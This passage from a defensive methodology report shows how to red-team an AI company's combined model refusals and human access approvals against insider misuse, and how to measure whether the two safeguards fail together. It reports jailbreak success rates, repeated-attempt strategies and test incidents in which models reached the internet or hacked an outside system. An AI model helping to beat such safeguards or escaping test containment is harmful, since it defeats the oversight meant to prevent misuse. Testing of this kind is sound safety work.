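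Tests with reduced safeguards have gone wrong repeatedly, even when specialists ran them. OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet several times during outside organisations' hacking tests. In one case, the AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access so agents could find their own tools, and had turned off the classifiers for cyberattacks. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. Before the first campaign, somebody who didn't build the replica should therefore try to reach the internet from inside it. Network monitoring should stay on in every arm, including the one with neither safeguard.

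The human approvers are the least realistic part of a replica. They know that it is an exercise, and if every request they see is an attack, they will soon reject everything. Mixing in honest requests, perhaps four for every dishonest one, makes the job more realistic, but it doesn't reproduce the pressure of having 30 requests waiting on a Friday afternoon.

The company can run a few live campaigns to measure how differently approvers act in the replica and at their normal desks. In these campaigns, testers send real approvers false requests for access to decoy files, with both safeguards fully on. If approvers accept 2 of 20 such requests in the replica and 9 of 20 at their normal desks, the replica makes the access control look much better than it is.

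### Who knows, and who has agreed

Defenders look harder when they expect an attack, so the European Commission keeps tests of banks secret from everybody except a small control team, the bank's management body, the testers, the firm that researches threats, and the authority. The control team uses a code name for the test. If an employee notices the attack, the control team contains the response and proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. An AI company also needs a team that can do this, because a security officer who doesn't know about the test may call the police about a colleague who is simulating a theft.

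Keeping the exercise secret conflicts with getting consent from the approvers it will deceive. None of the 17 articles of the EU regulation contains a rule on staff consent. A reasonable compromise is to tell all staff that tests may happen at any time in the next year and ask for their agreement, without giving dates. Staff should still behave normally during a test, because people can't stay on alert for a whole year. The control team should speak to each deceived approver soon afterwards.

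Records should identify approvers by role, not name, and managers should not use the results for discipline. Punishment would be unfair, and it would distort the next test because an approver who got into trouble for granting one false request will start rejecting honest ones.

Testers also need protection, because their work looks like a crime. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI red teams copy the written rules of engagement that conventional cybersecurity red teams agree with their hosts. These rules set the scope, the adversary to imitate, the red lines, the legal protection for testers acting in good faith, and the timetable for disclosing findings. In return, the red team promises to stay within the limits.

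The red lines for an insider test would normally forbid bribes, threats and any approach to colleagues' families, all of which real insiders may use. The company should list these exclusions alongside the results, because a low failure rate gives no evidence about methods that testers were not allowed to use.

### Stopping, cleaning up and guarding the findings

A campaign ends when the tester completes the task, runs out of time or reaches a limit in the rules. The whole exercise pauses if a tester gets near real weights or customer data, if anything crosses from the replica to the outside, or if a real security incident begins. The European Commission lets the head of the control team suspend a bank's test if it threatens data or important services. An AI company should also let any tester halt the exercise.

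Results that look settled are not a reason to stop early. A company will tend to overestimate the rate of joint failures if it stops after an early run of them, and will underestimate it if it stops before seeing any. If testers find a serious flaw partway through, engineers should fix the live system at once but leave the replica unchanged, so that the remaining campaigns test the same safeguards.

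By the end of the exercise, the control team will have working plans for beating both safeguards. It should write a restricted report with the steps, for the few people who will repair the flaws, and a second report for wider circulation that describes only classes of strategy. As far as possible, the restricted report should not go to anyone whose job would let them use the plans.

The European Commission gives banks a timetable that an AI company could adopt. Testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack. Within ten weeks, the defenders submit their own report and the two sides replay the attack together. The firm later has eight weeks to produce a repair plan that gives the root cause of each flaw and names the people or departments responsible for fixing it. Testers must also delete the passwords they captured and remove any tools they left behind. An AI company should also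 delete every model whose refusals the testers weakened and close every account they used, because a real insider could exploit any that remain.

### When leaders are among the insiders

For tests at banks, the European Commission requires a public authority to approve the control team, the scope and the attack plan. But the bank's own management body also approves the scope and receives progress reports. This is reasonable if the attackers are outside hackers, but if executives are among the possible insiders, it lets them leave their own powers out of the scope, learn when the test will happen and soften the results.

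At an AI company, board members with no executive role could commission the test instead. An outside body would approve the scope and add strategies of its own, including at least one that starts with an order from the company's leadership. The board members and the outside body would receive the full results on the same day, before any executive. The outside body needs its own copy because a board loyal to the chief executive may not use its power. The AI Security Institute recommends having third parties gather the evidence or assess it. Assessment alone is too weak here, because an assessor who sees only the company's data can't tell which campaigns the company chose not to run.

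Staff who pass findings to outsiders also need protection. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said that the three had violated policies on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, a control team that has to report on its own bosses will notice the firings. Before the test begins, the company should sign a list of what each person may tell the outside body, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed.

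Testing an executive's power is awkward even with these protections. A tester who pretends to be the chief executive only tests whether staff check identities. To learn whether staff would resist a real order, the board has to ask a real executive to give one, such as a request for an unmonitored helpful-only model in the replica. A cooperative executive will probably push less hard than a determined one, who could threaten careers. If staff give in anyway, the access control has clearly failed, but the company learns less if they refuse, because a determined executive might still have succeeded.

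### Common faults and their signs

Many faults show up in the records, and a pilot of perhaps 20 campaigns will catch most of them before they ruin the main results. The hardest problem to fix is a safeguard that never fails, because it leaves no failures to compare with the other safeguard's. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly defended model as their main target for this reason. A company can't learn about its own defences by testing a weaker model, but it can give testers more time to find failures.

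| Fault | Sign in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have too little access | They spend hours getting things that every employee has | Copy the accounts of real staff in the same role |
| All strategies come from past incidents | Free-choice testers succeed in ways that no assigned strategy covers | Have outsiders devise some strategies from the permission records |
| Stand-in tasks are too mild | The model helps with plain requests | Replace the tasks and compare refusal rates again |
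| Tasks are too hard | Testers often fail with neither safeguard on | Simplify the work and keep the permissions the same |
| One safeguard never fails | No failures, even when testers attack it alone | Allow more time, and report that dependence is unknown |
| Testers share methods | Several testers' requests suddenly have the same wording | Separate the testers and flag the affected campaigns |
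| Testers have stopped trying | Few attempts per campaign and early finishes | Change the bonus or shorten the shifts |
| Defenders know about the test | Approvers reject far more honest requests than they did the month before | Pause, and resume at a time nobody expects |
| Leg-ups give too much away | The access control "fails" right after a leg-up, with no further effort by the tester | Rewrite the leg-up and mark those results untested |

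## Calculating dependence and its uncertainty

Once scorers have judged both safeguards in every campaign, the results fit into a table of four counts. Suppose the 200 campaigns that continued past a block came out as follows. (These counts are invented and differ from those in the earlier design example.)

| | Access control failed | Access control held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal failed | 18 | 22 | 40 |
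| Refusal held | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The refusal's failure rate *r* is 40/200, or 20%. The access control's failure rate *a* is 15%, and the joint failure rate *j* is 9%. If the safeguards failed independently, both would fail in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of campaigns, or 6 out of 200. They failed together in 18 campaigns, three times as many.

Of the 40 campaigns that beat the refusal, 18 also beat the access control (45%), while 12 of the 160 that the refusal stopped would have beaten the access control (7.5%). If the two safeguards failed independently, both figures would be about 15%. The access control therefore stopped 55% of the campaigns that beat the refusal, whereas a developer who multiplied the two failure rates would have expected it to stop 85%.

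A team can also reverse the comparison to see what refusals add to the access control. The refusal failed in 18 of the 30 campaigns that beat the access control (60%) and in 22 of the other 170 (13%).

### Odds ratio, correlation and equivalent layers

The odds of a failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. When the refusal failed, the odds of the access control failing were 18 to 22, or 0.82. When the refusal held, they were 12 to 148, or 0.081. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of about 10, although the access control was only six times as likely to fail (45% compared with 7.5%). The odds ratio is harder to picture than the two percentages, but it is the same whichever safeguard the calculation starts with, and a team can combine odds ratios from different groups of campaigns. The odds ratio becomes infinite if one safeguard never fails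 alone.

The correlation *phi* compares the excess of joint failures with the amount of variation in each safeguard's results:

φ = (*j* − *ra*) / √(*r*(1 − *r*) × *a*(1 − *a*))

In this example, phi is 0.06 / 0.143 = 0.42. Phi is 0 under independence, but it can reach 1 only if both safeguards have the same failure rate. With rates of 15% and 20%, its maximum is √(0.15 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.85)) = 0.84. Phi is half its maximum here because 18 joint failures is halfway between the 6 expected under independence and the 30 possible given the access control's failure rate.

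Alotaibi and Ahmed rearrange the formula to calculate the joint rate from phi and the two separate rates. This works for the campaigns that produced the phi, but reusing it after either safeguard has changed is risky. For example, if better training cuts the refusal's failure rate to 2%, keeping phi at 0.42 gives a joint failure rate of 2.4%. This is impossible because the two safeguards can't fail together more often than the refusal fails.

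Yang proposes a measure that converts the joint rate into a number of layers. It is the number of independent safeguards of average strength that would let through as many campaigns as the real ones do. The average is the geometric mean of the failure rates, which for two safeguards is *g* = √(*ra*), or 17.3% here. The number of equivalent layers is the power to which *g* must be raised to give *j*:

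*n* = ln *j* / ln *g* = ln 0.09 / ln 0.173 = 1.37

Two independent safeguards would score 2. If every failure of the access control were also a failure of the refusal, the score would be at its minimum, ln 0.15 / ln 0.173 = 1.08. The minimum is above 1 because the stronger safeguard fails less often than the average of the two. The example's score of 1.37 is about a third of the way from the minimum to 2. It is within the range of 1.22 to 1.44 that Yang found for pairs of model judges when requests for human review counted as misses.

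The measure extends easily to three or more layers, but it is a poor guide to how safe a stack is. Two independent safeguards that each fail half the time score a perfect 2 and let through 25% of campaigns. The safeguards in the example score 1.37 but let through only 9%.

### Why the beta factor fits poorly

The nuclear engineers' *beta factor* (β), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause, is simpler. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, uses β to split a component's total failure probability *Q* into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a common-cause part, β*Q*. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. If two identical pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 0.1, a common cause stops both pumps 0.1% of the time, ten times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently.

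A refusal and an access control have different failure rates, so there is no single *Q*. The model can still be fitted to the example by assuming that a common cause is present in a share *c* of campaigns and always defeats both safeguards, which otherwise fail independently. Then *c* is the excess joint rate divided by the share of campaigns in which neither safeguard failed, or 0.06 / 0.74 = 8.1%. The common cause therefore accounts for 41% of the refusal's failures and 54% of the access control's, so the same data produce two beta factors.

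The NRC handbook states that the usual common-cause models assume all components in a group are equally reliable. It generally advises against grouping components that are different enough to need separate failure data. It also notes that not grouping them can understate the risk, since two unlike diesel generators may still share an environment and maintenance practices.

The beta factor also can't describe safeguards that fail together less often than independence predicts, and it attributes every excess joint failure to a common cause, even if the excess arises because some tasks are easier. Nuclear analysts can estimate the factor from long records, but a company running its first joint test has nothing comparable. The nuclear regulator's database has 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, and even so, Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for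 Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, say that identifying such events remains a matter of engineering judgement.

### A small set to report

The table gives each measure's value in the example, its value if the safeguards were independent, and its value if every access-control failure were a joint failure.

| Measure | Example | Independent | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 9% | 3% | 15% |
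| Joint rate divided by the product | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Access control's failure rate when the refusal fails | 45% | 15% | 75% |
| Access control's failure rate when the refusal holds | 7.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Odds ratio | 10 | 1 | Infinite |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Equivalent layers | 1.37 | 2 | 1.08 |

Most teams need only a few of these:

- the four counts, in total and for each strategy, from which a reader can calculate everything else
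- the joint failure rate, next to the rate that independence predicts
- the access control's failure rate when the refusal fails and when it holds
- the odds ratio, for comparing groups of campaigns and for statistical tests

The joint failure rate matters most for risk. Phi and equivalent layers are useful mainly for comparison with published studies, and the beta factor is best left out.

### Dependence from difficulty alone

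Differences in difficulty helped to make the jailbreak defences fail on the same requests, and a formula shows how large this effect can be. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived it for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They gave every input a difficulty θ, the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on a given input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

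chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected under independence, and the variance is the excess over that value. The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. In 99% of cases the input is one that every program handles correctly. On each of the other four inputs, between 10% and 70% of the programs that teams would write fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so two would fail together about 0.003% of the time if their failures were independent. They fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

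Refusals and access controls find different things difficult, so the later model by Littlewood and Miller, which Littlewood and colleagues also describe, suits them better. It gives each safeguard its own difficulty, and the excess becomes the covariance between the two:

*j* = *ra* + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the campaigns that often beat one safeguard also often beat the other, and negative if they rarely beat the other.

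In the 200-campaign example, suppose one group of testers played ordinary staff and the other played senior staff.

| Role | Campaigns | Refusal failed | Access control failed | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Senior | 100 | 35 | 25 | 8.75 | 16 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 9 | 18 |

The expected figures assume that the two safeguards fail independently within each role. Senior staff find both safeguards easier to beat, and this alone raises the expected number of joint failures from 6 to 9, which explains 3 of the 12 excess joint failures. The other 9 excess failures could come from a common cause, from chance, or from differences in difficulty that the two roles don't capture.

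If the access control had instead failed in 25 of the ordinary campaigns and 5 of the senior ones, its overall rate would still be 15%. The expected number of joint failures would be 1.25 + 1.75 = 3, half the 6 expected from the overall rates.

The odds ratio needs the same adjustment. In the ordinary campaigns, the refusal failed alone 3 times, the access control failed alone 3 times, and neither failed in 92. In the senior campaigns, the figures are 19, 9 and 56. The Mantel-Haenszel method first multiplies the two counts in which the safeguards' results agree and divides by the number of campaigns in the group:

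(2 × 92)/100 + (16 × 56)/100 = 10.8

It then does the same for the counts in which they disagree:

(3 × 3)/100 + (19 × 9)/100 = 1.8

The adjusted odds ratio is 10.8 / 1.8 = 6, down from 10. Yang used this kind of adjustment to check whether pooling three collections of unequal difficulty had created the overlap between the model judges, and found that it had not.

Adjusting for difficulty helps in applying the result to a different mix of people. The joint failure rate was 2% for ordinary staff and 16% for senior staff, so if ordinary staff made 90% of real attempts, the overall rate would be about 3.4%. The adjustment doesn't reduce the risk, since both safeguards still failed in 9% of the campaigns.

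The team should not adjust for strategy in the same way, because most of the common causes on its list work through a particular strategy. Suppose one strategy beat the refusal in 14 of its 20 campaigns, the access control in 12 and both in 9. If the safeguards failed independently within that strategy, we would expect 8.4 joint failures, so they look almost independent. But the exercise is meant to find strategies that beat each safeguard most of the time. These counts can't show whether the strategy exploits a common cause or is good at two unrelated things. Investigators have to read the records of the nine campaigns to find out.

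Difficulty is hard to measure directly. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating it for one input would take many independently written programs. An AI company can measure it more easily for refusals, since it can send its model the same request hundreds of times. It can't do that with a human approver, who would soon notice the repetition.

### Exact intervals and clustered campaigns

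Another 200 campaigns could produce more or fewer than 18 joint failures, so each rate needs an interval. The *exact*, or Clopper-Pearson, interval suits small counts. The 95% interval for the joint rate runs from 5.4% to 13.9%. If the true rate were below 5.4%, the chance of seeing 18 or more joint failures would be under 2.5%, and if it were above 13.9%, the chance of seeing 18 or fewer would also be under 2.5%.

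When the refusal fails, the same method gives an interval of 29% to 62% for the access control's failure rate. This interval is wide because the refusal failed in only 40 campaigns. When the refusal holds, the interval is 4% to 13%. A standard approximation gives an interval of about 4 to 24 for the odds ratio. To get an interval for equivalent layers, Yang converts the two ends of the joint rate's interval, which here gives 1.13 to 1.66. This range is wider than necessary because the conversion holds the single-layer rates fixed, although they tend to rise and fall with the joint rate. Letting all three rates vary gives about 1.23 to 1.52.

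All these calculations assume that each campaign is a fresh piece of evidence, but 20 campaigns with the same strategy will tend to end the same way. Suppose that of the 18 joint failures, one strategy produced nine, another seven, and two others one each, while the remaining six strategies produced none. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in results that lies between strategies instead of within them. For this pattern it is about 0.3. With *m* campaigns per strategy and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the standard correction divides the number of campaigns by:

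1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

If the intraclass correlation is 0.3, the 200 campaigns provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval for the joint failure rate widens to roughly 2% to 25%. A correlation of that size is not extreme. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's model of attacks on Vicuna, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

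Running more campaigns with the same strategies barely helps. Doubling them to 40 per strategy raises the effective number of campaigns from about 30 to 31, and with ten strategies that number can never exceed 33. Spreading the original 200 campaigns over 20 strategies raises it to 54. A team that can run more campaigns should usually use them to test new strategies.

This correction is necessary if the ten strategies represent a larger set that insiders might use. If the claim covers only these ten, in equal proportions, differences between them are not sampling error, and the narrower interval is reasonable as far as strategies are concerned. Campaigns also cluster by tester and task. One skilled tester could account for many of the joint failures, so the team should calculate the intraclass correlations for testers and tasks too.

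Resampling is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a formula for the interval. A computer draws ten strategies at random from the ten in the exercise, allowing repeats, and recalculates every measure from their campaigns. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, about 11% of draws (0.8¹⁰) leave out both of the strategies that produced most of the joint failures, and in those draws the joint failure rate averages only about 1%. The result therefore depends heavily on two strategies, which the overall figure of 9% doesn't show. With only ten strategies, the intervals from this method will tend to be too narrow.

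### When both never fail together

With strong safeguards, a team may see no joint failures, in which case it can only set an upper limit on the true joint failure rate, *j*. The chance that *n* independent campaigns produce no joint failures is (1 − *j*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *j* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. If 200 campaigns produce no joint failures, the limit is 1.5%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 campaigns with no joint failures.

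Higher confidence requires more tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and that a rate of 0.01% takes 46,000. Engineers completed testing on that larger scale for the protection system software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, but human testers can't run that many campaigns.

Clustering makes the upper limit much higher. If 200 campaigns with no joint failures are equivalent to only 30 independent ones, the limit is about 9.5%. A team that observes no joint failures also can't calculate the intraclass correlation for them, so it has to assume a value. The intraclass correlations for refusal failures and for access control failures are a sensible guide.

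The absence of joint failures also doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, let alone that each is less likely to fail when the other does. Suppose each fails in 5% of campaigns. Independence then predicts an average of 0.5 joint failures in 200 campaigns, so there is about a 60% chance of seeing none. The upper limit of 1.5% on the joint failure rate is still six times the 0.25% that independence predicts. Yang similarly treats any result with five or fewer joint failures as giving only bounds on the number of equivalent layers.

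### Repeating some of the campaigns

Luck affects whether a campaign succeeds, and a team can measure how much by repeating some campaigns. A different tester from the same group might repeat 40 of them with the same strategies and tasks. The team then calculates phi between the first and second results, separately for the refusal and the access control, to measure how consistently each safeguard responds to the same attack.

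These figures help to interpret the phi of 0.42 between the two safeguards. If the refusal's results on the first and second runs have a phi of only 0.45, adding the access control is not much better than making the insider beat the same refusal twice, because the two safeguards are correlated almost as strongly as two runs of the refusal. If the phi between runs is 0.80, the access control adds protection that repeating the refusal would not.

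Repeats also help locate the source of the overlap. The team can compare the refusal result from the first run with the access control result from the second. Any association across runs must come from what stayed the same, such as the task, the strategy and the role. If phi is 0.42 within a run and 0.15 across runs, most of the overlap comes from something particular to each run, perhaps the tester's skill or the wording of a lie told to both the model and the approver. With 40 repeats, each phi is uncertain by about ±0.3, so only a large difference between the two is informative.

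Randomness in the results can also hide a connection between the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed correct for this by dividing phi by the square root of the product of the two safeguards' correlations with themselves. If both self-correlations are 0.6, the example's phi of 0.42 becomes 0.70. The correction is unstable. For 8 of their 21 pairs it gave a value above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, and they took this to mean that the overlap was already as large as the noise allowed. The corrected figure may help explain the overlap, but it should not replace the measured joint failure rate, because an insider faces the safeguards with all their randomness.

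Scoring also adds noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same responses judged repeatedly and found an average correlation of 0.93 between two sets of verdicts. A joint test can measure this noise by giving a sample of logs to a second pair of scorers, which takes less work than repeating campaigns.

### Why a non-significant result does not show independence

A company with less time might run only 40 campaigns. Suppose the refusal fails in 8 of them, the access control in 6 and both in 3. The single-layer failure rates are the same as before, 20% and 15%, but the joint failure rate is 7.5%, two and a half times the predicted 3%. Fisher's exact test, the usual test of association for small tables, gives a p-value of 0.08. This is not significant at the common 5% threshold, and the result could be misread as showing that the safeguards are independent.

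The odds ratio is 5.8, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.9 to 37, so the data are consistent with both independence and a stronger connection than in the 200-campaign example. The p-value is high mainly because the exercise was small. For the full 200 campaigns, the same test gives a p-value below one in a million, but this overstates the evidence because the test does not account for clustering.

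To support a claim of independence, a team needs an *equivalence test*. Before the exercise, the team decides how much dependence would be too small to matter, for example an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2. The team can claim approximate independence only if the whole 90% interval lies inside that range. Yang's rules and judges failed this test partly because Yang had too little data. For three of the four pairs, the interval would have been wider than the permitted range even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. When requests for review counted as misses, the fourth pair passed at first, but failed after Yang corrected for having tested four pairs.

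By a standard approximation, a team testing safeguards with failure rates of 20% and 15% needs about 280 independent campaigns to have any chance of passing such a test, and even then it passes only if the measured odds ratio is almost exactly 1. It needs about 870 to have an 80% chance of passing if the safeguards are in fact independent. Clustering increases both numbers, and so do stronger safeguards, because they fail less often.

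Few companies will be able to run that many campaigns with human testers. A team that runs fewer should report that it detected no dependence and give the interval for the odds ratio. It can still put an upper limit on the joint failure rate without assuming that the safeguards are independent. In the 40-campaign exercise, the exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 20%.

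## Allowing for an insider who chooses the best strategy

The calculations so far weight the strategies equally, because the team ran 20 campaigns for each. A dishonest employee will instead use whichever strategy looks most likely to work. The most serious objection to a joint test is therefore that its joint failure rate, however precise, does not measure the chance that a determined insider succeeds.

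### What the average hides

Keep the totals from the 200-campaign example, but suppose that one strategy produced 12 of the 18 joint failures.

| | Campaigns | Refusal failed | Access control failed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst strategy for the company | 20 | 14 | 13 | 12 (60%) |
| Other nine strategies | 180 | 26 | 17 | 6 (3.3%) |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 18 (9%) |

The 9% average describes neither row. It would be right only for an insider who chose among the ten strategies by drawing lots.

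The average is also misleading about how much the access control adds. The control stopped 22 of the 40 campaigns that beat the refusal (55%), but only 2 of the 14 that used the worst strategy, compared with 20 of the 26 that used the other nine.

Alotaibi and Ahmed think the comparison with engineering fails here, because models of shared failure in redundant equipment assume a fixed mix of inputs, even if nobody knows what it is. An attacker who can see what two safeguards have in common chooses the inputs, so the dependence between the safeguards' failures changes with the attacker. They recommend naming the attacker alongside any estimate and treating a result from a weak attacker as the most favourable case. They also cite earlier research in which defences that had withstood a fixed set of attacks repeatedly failed once attackers could adapt to them.

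How often a real insider succeeds depends partly on what they know. An insider who has a 50% chance of choosing the most effective strategy, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, defeats both safeguards about 32% of the time. The testers had an advantage because the team gave them the strategy, but an employee of ten years may know a better one that the team never listed.

### Retesting the worst strategy

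The team noticed this strategy because it had the highest score of the ten, and the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose all ten strategies really beat both safeguards 9% of the time. Each would average about two joint failures in 20 campaigns, but the highest score among the ten would average about four, or 20%. A team that reported 20% as the strategy's success rate would be reporting more than double the true rate.

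Luck of this kind can't explain 12 joint failures in 20. If the campaigns were independent, the chance that any of ten such strategies would score that high would be less than one in a million. So this strategy almost certainly defeats both controls more often than average, but its true rate may be well below 60%. The exact 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%, and it doesn't reflect how the team selected the strategy or that only five testers ran those 20 campaigns.

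The team should therefore run the strategy again with new testers and new tasks, leaving the safeguards unchanged and fixing the number of campaigns beforehand. If the strategy beats both safeguards in 18 of 40 new campaigns, its estimated success rate is 45%, with an interval from 29% to 62%. Pooling all 60 campaigns would give 50%, but that figure includes any luck in the first 20 campaigns that helped the strategy get selected. If the top scores are close, the team should retest the top two or three strategies, since the most effective one may have placed second by chance.

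Published attack success rates often fall when someone rechecks them. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, studied jailbreaks that an automated judge had scored as successful. When they required the judge to give that verdict ten times out of ten, instead of once, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The rates didn't fall when the judge's randomness was turned off, so the lost successes were borderline cases that the judge had sometimes passed by chance.

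A retest shouldn't copy the ten-out-of-ten rule, though. A strategy that works 45% of the time would almost never work ten times in a row, and an insider may need it to work only once.

### When an insider can try again

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. After 100 attempts it is 95%.

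A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring when an insider can try many times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of current models, reports a 1.4% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one of 50 would succeed.

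Repeating a plain request can work nearly as often as using a specialised jailbreak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 160 plain requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The earlier study had reported 88% for the most successful of 17 specialised jailbreaks, also taking the best of about 50 tries, though with a different judge.

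The 26% figure is based on each of ten attempts having an independent 3% chance of success. If the strategy instead always works on 3% of approvers and never on the rest, ten attempts on the same approver still have only a 3% chance of success. The chance is therefore between 3% and 26% for an insider who learns nothing from failure, and could be higher than 26% for one who does learn.

The insider's best strategy may also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two jailbreaks on GPT-4.1-mini. One did worse on a single attempt but overtook the other by the fifteenth. They also modelled how the chance of success varied between requests, which let them use 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of under two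 percentage points. A joint test will rarely have that much data, but testers should still log the result of every attempt within a campaign, because the best strategy over one working day may not be the best over a year.

Detection limits what persistence can achieve. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the insider caught. The insider gets another attempt only after failing without being caught, which has probability *q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The chance of success within *n* attempts is then:

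*p*(1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*)

With *p* at 3%, this gives:

| Chance of being caught after each failure | Success within ten attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 24% |
| 20% | 12% | 13% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |

Even a 10% chance of being caught makes a large difference to a patient insider. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that realistic tests of outsiders attacking a company-hosted model should limit the number of attempts, because the company can ban users and fix weaknesses. An employer can also fire an insider it catches.

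A failed attempt may be riskier for the insider with one safeguard than with the other. A refusal might alert nobody, while a rejected access request leaves a colleague wondering why somebody made it. The insider can then retry the model as often as needed and ask the approver only once. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of defeating its safeguard. Twenty unnoticed tries give an 88% chance of getting the model's help, so both safeguards fail 8.8% of the time instead of 1%, even without a common cause.

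### Measuring effort

Success rates are of little use for comparing safeguards that experts always beat eventually. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, in every system they tested. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new method.

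FAR.AI, a safety research group, measures an attacker's effort in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. Its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

A joint test needs three such measurements, taken with comparable testers and tasks: the time to beat the refusal alone, the access control alone, and both together. Suppose that with the worst-case strategy the median times are two hours for the refusal and four for the access control. If no work on one safeguard helps with the other, beating both should take about six hours. If it takes four hours and ten minutes, the refusal has added only ten minutes, or 8% of the two hours it takes to beat alone. The same work has defeated both safeguards, and the team should look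 for the common cause. If beating both takes eight hours, the safeguards are reinforcing each other, perhaps because a refusal made an approver wary.

A small amount of extra time doesn't always mean the two safeguards are dependent. If the refusal took only ten minutes to beat on its own, it would add ten minutes even if the safeguards were unrelated. In that case the refusal is weak, and separating it from the access control would not help.

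Across all ten strategies, only 9% of campaigns beat both safeguards within the eight hours allowed. Averaging only their times would make the safeguards look easier to beat than they are, so the team should record the other campaigns as taking "more than eight hours". The team can then calculate a median time only for strategies that succeed more than half the time. For the rest, it can report the share of campaigns that succeeded by each hour, much like the effort curves that Clymer and colleagues propose for safety cases.

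Hours are also becoming a worse measure of the effort and risk an attack involves for an insider. An AI agent can read a company's entire approval policy in minutes, but it can't stop colleagues from remembering that someone asked them for a favour. Testers should therefore also count the people they approached, the approvals they requested and the unusual log entries they left.

### What the testers missed

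Repeating the same tests will not reveal a strategy that nobody tried. At least one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two attack programs got past the guard model on 64 attempts, and on 55 of those only the second program succeeded, so testing the first program alone would have missed those 55.

The free-choice arm, in which testers plan their own attacks, gives some idea of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose the company expands this arm from 40 campaigns to 200, and 24 of them succeed. Investigators sort the successes into nine kinds by how they beat the safeguards. Four kinds account for 19 successes, and the other five appear once each.

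We can estimate the chance that the next success will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of successes. This *Good-Turing estimate* is 5/24, or about 21%. The reasoning is that any of the 24 successes could have come last. The last one would have been of a new kind only if no other success shared its kind, which is true of five of the 24.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). Ecologists use it to estimate how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet recorded. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how Marcel Böhme applied the same idea to software, treating each new kind of program behaviour as a species and the test inputs as the sample.

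Dividing by all 200 campaigns instead gives a 2.5% chance that the next campaign will succeed in a new way. Another 40 campaigns would therefore reveal about one new way to succeed, which helps in deciding whether to continue.

With so few successes, the estimate is rough, and it depends on how investigators sort them. If they decide that two of the five one-off successes were the same trick, only three kinds appear once and the estimate falls to 12.5%. If they split a kind seen twice into two, it rises to 29%. The team should therefore set the sorting rules in advance, as with the scoring rules.

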